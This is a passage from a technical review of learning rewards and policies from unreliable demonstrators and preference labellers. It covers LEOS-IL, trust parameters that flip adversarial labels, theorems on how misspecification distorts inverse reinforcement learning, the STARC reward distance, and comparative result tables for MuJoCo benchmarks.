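The assumption doesn't exclude the last combination, which swaps good and bad. LEOS-IL needs an expert's checks to detect this swap. If most of the checked labels are wrong, LEOS-IL reverses all the labels.

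The reliability of a single check depends on the quality of the labels. When the demonstrators' skills varied widely, at least 99.9% of the labels were correct before refinement, so checking one randomly chosen action would almost always identify the right orientation. When every demonstrator was poor, only 90.3% were correct on the Ant task and 86.4% on Walker2d. One random check would then pick the wrong orientation about 10% of the time on Ant and 14% on Walker2d. Taking the majority of five independent checks would reduce these error rates to about 1% and 2%.

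### Signed trust in preference labels

The same ambiguity arises when people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, labellers compare two trajectories at a time, and the learner looks for a reward that explains their choices. T-REX treats all such comparisons as equally reliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead give each labeller $k$ a trust parameter $\beta_k$ that can be negative:

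$$P(k \text{ prefers } \tau_i \text{ to } \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j).$$

A labeller with a positive β tends to prefer the better trajectory, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a negative β is an adversary who consistently prefers the worse trajectory. The learner can reverse the adversary's answers and use them as evidence. Robust Bayesian IRL can't do this with a cheating taxi driver.

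The method, TTP, learns the reward and the trust parameters together by minimising the negative log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$. If $y$ is 1 when the labeller prefers $\tau_i$ and 0 otherwise, the gradient for trust is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta_k} = \sum \left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k\Delta}} - y\right]\Delta,$$

summed over the pairs that labeller $k$ compared. Suppose the current reward puts $\tau_i$ ahead by 2 and the labeller has β = 0. If the labeller agrees, the term is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, and gradient descent raises β. If the labeller disagrees, the term is +1 and β falls. Random answers cancel out on average.

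The gradient measures agreement with the current reward, which may be wrong. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every $\beta_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a correct reward with one adversary fits the record exactly as well as an inverted reward with three adversaries.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that this sign can be the only important ambiguity left. If the comparisons link all the trajectories, and shared pairs link the labellers, the data determine the reward up to a constant, a scale and a sign. Setting the largest absolute trust to 1 fixes the scale.

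### Why early training follows the majority

The stabilised version of TTP starts from a reward of zero for everything, so Δ = 0 for every pair and the trust gradient is also zero. The method also scales the trust parameters so that every labeller starts with a trust of 1. Each label therefore has the same influence on the first update of the reward, and three reliable labellers outvote one adversary. Once the reward points roughly in the right direction, the adversary's answers conflict with it and the adversary's trust falls below zero. From then on, the adversary's answers strengthen the correct reward.

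The standard version starts from a large random reward. The first changes in trust then depend on which labellers happen to agree with it. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated labels, using 200 random seeds for each group of labellers. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one:

| Labellers | Standard version correct | Stabilised version correct |
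|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversary | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversaries | 62.5% | 0% |

They also tried adversaries who were less consistent or who reversed only some of their answers. Across all five kinds of adversary, the standard version was correct on about 16% to 39% of seeds and the stabilised version on all of them. With ten labellers, the stabilised version was correct about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered adversaries, and close to chance when the numbers were equal.

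An arbitrary starting direction would explain a success rate of about half, but not why the standard version did clearly worse than that with a reliable majority. The standard version also has an unusually bad starting point, with initial differences in reward roughly three times as large as an ordinary neural network produces. When those differences were reduced to about a third of their size, the method succeeded on at least 92% of seeds in each group with more reliable labellers than adversaries.

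Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with three reliable labellers and one adversary. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner given the true reward. PEBBLE, which treats all labellers as equally reliable, almost never succeeded, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TTP. The proof about the remaining ambiguity doesn't apply to these robot tests, because no two labellers compared the same pair.

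A consistent adversary can be more useful than a random labeller. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable labellers and three random ones produced a return of 263. Replacing one of the random labellers with an adversary raised it to 533. This kind of replacement raised the return in three of the four cases tested.

All the labellers in these tests were simulated, and each adversary's goal was the opposite of what the others wanted to teach. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a labeller who disagrees may instead have legitimate preferences. If three people judge routes by speed and a fourth by scenery, and the scenic routes are slow, TTP may give the fourth person negative trust. It would then treat their preference for scenic routes as further evidence in favour of the fast routes.

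### How small errors in the model become large errors in the reward

Even a learner with suitable assumptions will get some details of human behaviour wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much such errors can distort the learned reward. They use a distance between rewards that ignores harmless differences such as scale and potential shaping. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

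They call a behavioural model robust to data from a somewhat different model, at a given tolerance, if every reward that explains the data under the first model lies within that tolerance of the true reward. One of their theorems concerns the discount factor. Let $f_\gamma$ be any behavioural model whose policies stay the same when the reward changes by potential shaping with $\gamma$. This includes perfect optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximum entropy. If $\gamma_1 \ne \gamma_2$, then $f_{\gamma_1}$ is not robust to data from $f_{\gamma_2}$ at any tolerance below 0.5. The theorem holds in every environment where actions affect the next state, for any discount factor used in the distance between rewards, and however close $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are.

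The charge and refund for the old town show why. Suppose a driver has a discount factor of 0.9 per junction, the learner assumes 0.95, and the route through the old town is really 2 minutes better than the other route. Now add an imaginary charge of 95 minutes for entering the old town and a refund of 100 minutes at the next junction. At a discount factor of 0.95, the refund is worth 95 minutes on entry and cancels the charge, so the learner can't tell this reward from the correct one. At the driver's own discount factor, the refund is worth only 90 minutes, so the old town route loses 5 minutes and ranks 3 minutes behind the other route.

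If the learner assumed 0.901 instead, the same distortion would require a refund of 5,000. The theorem covers tiny errors because it allows rewards of any size. If the learner knew that no hidden refund exceeded 10 minutes, an error of 0.05 in the discount factor could shift the comparison by at most half a minute, and the old town would stay ahead. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but note that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

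They prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose one reward function gives 10 for trying a bridge if it is open and −10 if it is closed, and another gives the reverse. A driver who thinks the bridge is open half the time is indifferent to trying it under both reward functions. If the bridge is actually open 60% of the time, the expected reward for trying it is 2 under the first function and −2 under the second.

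Another theorem covers any small change in the observed policy, including sampling error from a limited record. With β = 1, a driver takes the ring road 50.25% of the time if it has an advantage of 0.01 minutes, and 49.75% of the time if it has an equal disadvantage. Opposite rewards therefore produce almost the same policy. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of charges and refunds that don't affect behaviour.

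By contrast, a wrong β does no harm in this analysis if everyone has the same β, because it only rescales the reward. This is consistent with the earlier simulations, where overestimating β led to worse rewards, because Skalse and Abate assume that the learner observes the policy exactly and finds a reward that fits it perfectly.

Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann model can tolerate an error exactly when the demonstrator still behaves like a Boltzmann agent whose reward is close to the true one, apart from harmless differences. IRLEED's reward bias represents this kind of error, so a small bias is safe even for a learner that ignores it. False beliefs and short-sightedness need not take this form.

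These are worst-case results, so a single pair of badly confused rewards is enough to make a model count as not robust. They don't show how often a learner with a sensible prior would choose the wrong reward from such a pair. Typical errors can be much milder. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, for example, modelling the right type of bias helped even when the assumed strength was slightly wrong.

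## How strong is the evidence that the learned rewards are more accurate?

The theorems on misspecification describe the worst reward a learner could choose. Experiments can show how good the learned rewards usually are, but most experiments in this field measure something else. The table covers the main methods that estimate reliability or use outside information about quality. It also includes ILEED and LEOS-IL for comparison, although neither estimates the true reward.

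| Method | What the experiments measured | Source of the bad behaviour | Compared with | Runs | Data from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Bayesian IRL | Reward error, action ranking, detection of bad trips, prediction of unseen trips | Simulated low β; empty taxis and detours | Plain Bayesian IRL, version with a Gaussian prior | Not reported | Taxi drivers |
| VILD | Policy return | Noise added to an optimal policy's actions | Maximum-entropy IRL, four adversarial methods, three offline methods | 5 | Only in the 2020 follow-up |
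| IRLEED | Policy return; a picture of the reward in one grid setting | Simulated low β and reward bias; weak policies; mismatched recordings | Maximum-entropy IRL, inverse soft-Q learning, ILEED | 100 per grid setting; 5 to 30 elsewhere | Some Atari recordings |
| ILEED (no reward) | Policy return; estimated skill of chess players | Random actions; real people's errors | Cloning, GAIL, offline reinforcement learning | 3 to 100 | Robot operators, chess players |
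| LEOS-IL (no true reward) | Policy return, accuracy of labels and estimated shares | A partly trained policy | Cloning, ILEED, three adversarial methods | 5 | None |
| Feasible reward set | Gap of the optimal policy under the learned reward; scoring of correct answers | Demonstrators who know only part of the task | Maximum-entropy IRL with β fixed at 1 | 20 maps; 10 for the language model | None |
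| T-REX | Policy return | Partly trained policies; novice players | The best demonstration | Best of 3 | Players in one test, rankings in another |
| TTP | Correlation with the true reward; task success | Simulated random labellers and adversaries | PEBBLE, RIME | 200 per group in the reward test | None |

Researchers examined the learned reward itself for robust Bayesian IRL, IRLEED, the feasible-set method and TTP. In all four cases, programs supplied the demonstrations or labels, so the evidence about rewards comes from simulated mistakes. Researchers also tested robust Bayesian IRL and IRLEED on human data, but those tests measured prediction, detection or policy return rather than the learned reward.

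Simulated mistakes are a poor substitute for real ones if they follow the learner's own model. Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard behavioural models. Video games could help because their scores are known, so researchers could compare them with rewards learned from human players. Beliaev and Pedarsani used human recordings from two Atari games, but compared only the scores of the learned policies.

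IRLEED's Atari result is fairly solid evidence about policies, despite using only five seeds. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 155 points higher than inverse soft-Q learning in Space Invaders and 1,154 points higher in Qbert, while the reported variation between seeds was at most 61 and 376 points, respectively. The comparison is also well controlled, because IRLEED is inverse soft-Q learning with a β and a bias network added for each demonstrator.

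ILEED's comparison with GAIL is less even. In the MiniGrid tests, Beliaev and colleagues restarted both ILEED and cloning 20 times and kept each method's run with the highest likelihood. They ran GAIL only once because its loss doesn't indicate which run is best, but this means an unlucky run could have hurt GAIL more than the other two methods.

### Why policy return is the usual measure

Skalse and Abate note that an accurate reward is essential for learning an expert's preferences, but not for imitating the expert. Most of the methods in the table are meant for imitation.

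Return is also easy to measure. To score VILD, Tangkaratt and colleagues ran each learned policy for 10 test trajectories and added up the simulator's own rewards. Comparing learned rewards with the true ones is harder when a neural network computes the learned rewards, because there is no short list of weights to compare with the true weights.

However, a second algorithm turns the reward into a policy, and its failures also lower the return. Pan and colleagues trained one version of GAIL on only the good actions in their data, so misjudged demonstrations could not affect it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it earned only 58% of the return of the policy that had supplied those actions. Kim and colleagues avoided measuring a trained policy in their language-model experiment, partly because this extra stage can make the result harder to interpret.

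The order of training also affects how strong the evidence is. T-REX trains its policy on a finished reward, so a high return is evidence that this reward is useful. VILD trains its policy while the reward is still changing, so a new policy trained only on the final reward might not learn the same behaviour. Training a new policy this way would be a better test of VILD's final reward.

### Raw error and standardised distance

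As explained earlier, mean squared error penalises harmless differences between the learned and true rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that such raw distances can also miss serious differences. Two rewards that rank all policies in opposite order can be arbitrarily close if the values of both are near zero.

The standardised distance in their theorems, called STARC, avoids both problems. Calculating it takes three steps:

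1. Consider all rewards that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, to get a standardised reward $s(R)$. If the length is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the length of the difference between the two standardised rewards:

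$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12\,\big\|s(R_1)-s(R_2)\big\|_2.$$

Take the earlier example of three roads, with true rewards of 0, −1 and −5, and suppose that a driver faces the same choice again and again. Potential shaping can then only add the same constant to all three rewards, so step 1 amounts to subtracting their average. The true reward becomes (2, 1, −3), and dividing by its length gives (0.53, 0.27, −0.80). The table compares the truth with three possible learned rewards:

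| Learned rewards for the three roads | Mean squared error | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 50 | 7,102 | 0 |
| 0, −1, −0.77 | 6.0 | 0.51 |
| −2.02, −2.01, −1.97 | 4.8 | 1 |

The first reward is ten times the true reward plus 100, so it leads to the same choices. The second is the one maximum-entropy IRL learned from the earlier record with bad drivers, and it swaps the order of the two worse roads. The third is almost the same for every road but reverses the true ranking. Mean squared error puts the three in the wrong order, with the third as the most accurate.

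The standardised distance depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so two rewards with a distance of zero in one city may have a nonzero distance in another where a bridge closes more often. Like raw error, it can only be calculated when the true reward is known.

Zheng and colleagues measured the accuracy of the learned rewards in their grid worlds by mean squared error. Their reliable trajectories had an average β of 0.9, but plain Bayesian IRL assumed a β of 1, so it would have learned a reward about 10% too small even without any bad trajectories. This difference in scale would not change any routes, but it would count as an error. It could therefore explain part of the robust method's advantage on this measure.

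Their score for ranking actions also depends on the scale of the learned reward. It adds up the learned action probabilities, giving more weight to actions that rank higher under the true reward. Multiplying a correct reward by ten makes the best action more probable, so it can raise the score without improving the ranking. As explained earlier, their test on unseen taxi trips and IRLEED's grid-world returns can also favour an overconfident learner.

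Beliaev and Pedarsani could have calculated the standardised distance in their grid worlds, where they knew the true reward. That calculation would have shown whether IRLEED's higher returns came with a more accurate reward or partly with a larger one.

Kim and colleagues' measure is closer to what is needed because it tests the learned reward directly, but it only checks how that reward rates the truly optimal policy. A reward can pass this test and still rank the second-best road last, which would matter if the best road closed. The standardised distance accounts for how a reward ranks all policies.

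### A test of older methods by other authors

Pan and colleagues compared LEOS-IL with several earlier methods, including ILEED and RIL-Co, the method with a symmetric loss. They used four robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each robot, they saved a fully trained policy and an early, much weaker one. On Ant, for example, these policies had returns of 6,766 and 1,266. Each of six demonstrators supplied 5,000 state–action pairs, mixing the two policies in different proportions.

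The table gives returns averaged over five seeds and the last five checkpoints of each run. "Mixed" means the demonstrators' shares of good actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and "poor" means they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. WGAIL is a version of GAIL that estimates a weight for each recorded action. The last column shows GAIL trained on only the good actions.

| Task and demonstrators | Average of the data | Cloning | ILEED | GAIL | RIL-Co | WGAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
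|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mixed | 4,016 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 9,989 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, mixed | 191 | 21 | 17 | 77 | 29 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 3,097 | 308 | 440 | 949 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, poor | 1,816 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
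| HalfCheetah, poor | 5,222 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, poor | 71 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d, poor | 1,063 | 437 | 605 | 738 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL outperformed every method without quality labels in all eight tests. Its lead over ILEED and cloning is hard to interpret, because LEOS-IL trained in the simulator for 3 million steps, while those two learned only from the 30,000 recorded pairs. GAIL, RIL-Co and WGAIL also trained in the simulator, so they offer a fairer comparison. With mixed demonstrators, LEOS-IL's return was 2.0 to 3.5 times that of the best of these three. On HalfCheetah, however, its return was still below the average in its training data.

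The data also suit LEOS-IL because they match the model it assumes. Each demonstrator's record combines state-action pairs from two separate policies, one good and one bad, so nobody switches between good and bad actions during a run. If only the good policy reaches a certain posture, every recorded action in that posture is good, whoever supplied it. ILEED infers expertise from demonstrators acting differently in the same state, which would be rare here. LEOS-IL can also learn from which states each demonstrator supplies, since better demonstrators supply more of the postures that the good policy reaches.

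ILEED models mistakes as a wider spread around the optimal actions, which also fits these tests poorly because the weak policy's mistakes are systematic.

RIL-Co needs most actions to be good, but exactly half were good in the mixed tests and only a tenth in the poor ones. Its return of 102 on Ant, far below that of the weak policy, shows how badly it can fail when most actions aren't good. On Walker2d, however, it did better than all the other older methods in both tests.

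With mixed demonstrators, ILEED scored below cloning on HalfCheetah and Swimmer and above it on Ant and Walker2d. Based on the reported variation between seeds, none of these differences exceeds about 1.6 standard errors. The results therefore don't establish that ILEED is worse than cloning on any of these tasks, but they also don't show much benefit from estimating expertise. Pan and colleagues repeated each run ten times and kept the version with the highest likelihood, which gave both methods a reasonable chance to perform well.

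The offline methods' scores also depend on when training stops. On Swimmer with mixed demonstrators, ILEED's best checkpoint averaged 345, slightly above the fully trained policy's 340, but its last five checkpoints averaged 17. Cloning fell from 329 to 21 by the same measures. ILEED's best checkpoint also beat cloning's on HalfCheetah, 3,546 to 3,353. Both methods reached a good policy for Swimmer and then got worse with more training, though a user without the true reward couldn't tell which checkpoints were best.

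LEOS-IL's return of 6,085 on Ant is probably a little high by chance. That run used five expert checks, and repeating the experiment with one, three, seven or nine gave between 5,434 and 5,981. The checks only determine whether to reverse all the labels, so most of this variation is probably random. Even the lowest return is more than three times WGAIL's.

A more serious concern is that LEOS-IL assumes good and bad actions are equally common when it scores them. With poor demonstrators on Ant, raising the assumed share of good actions from 50% to 60% lowered the return from 5,932 to 2,928. At 40%, LEOS-IL labelled every action as bad, so it had nothing to imitate. Pan and colleagues used 50% throughout and got good results, but someone with real data would have no true returns to check that choice against.

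### Comparing scores from different papers

None of the studies in the table tested robust Bayesian IRL, VILD and IRLEED on the same data. Their published scores can't fill this gap, even where the tasks have the same name. LEOS-IL's return of 8,751 on HalfCheetah looks much better than VILD's 4,559. But the optimal policy in the VILD experiments earned only 4,624 there, compared with 15,948 for the fully trained policy in the LEOS-IL experiments. Dividing by these figures gives a different picture:

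| Task | VILD, Gaussian noise | LEOS-IL, mixed demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99% | 55% |
| Ant | 86% | 90% |
| Walker2d | 70% | 70% |

These percentages don't show which method is better either. VILD learned from ten demonstrators whose actions contained random noise, while LEOS-IL learned from six who mixed two policies. The two teams also used different reinforcement learning algorithms for these tasks.

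Pan and colleagues independently tested ILEED and RIL-Co, but not a method that learns reliability and the true reward together. The original RIL-Co experiments also compared RIL-Co with VILD, but Voot Tangkaratt led the development of both methods, so that comparison wasn't independent. Kim and colleagues cite ILEED and IRLEED as background for the maximum-entropy method they compare with their own, but that method doesn't estimate reliability, so its poor results are little evidence about IRLEED.

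A fair comparison of the three methods could use small grid worlds, since robust Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every reward it samples. The demonstrators should include some with occasional gross errors, some with noisy actions and some with consistent biases, so that no method has the right model for all of them. Reporting the standardised distance for each group would show which method's rewards were more accurate for each kind of mistake.
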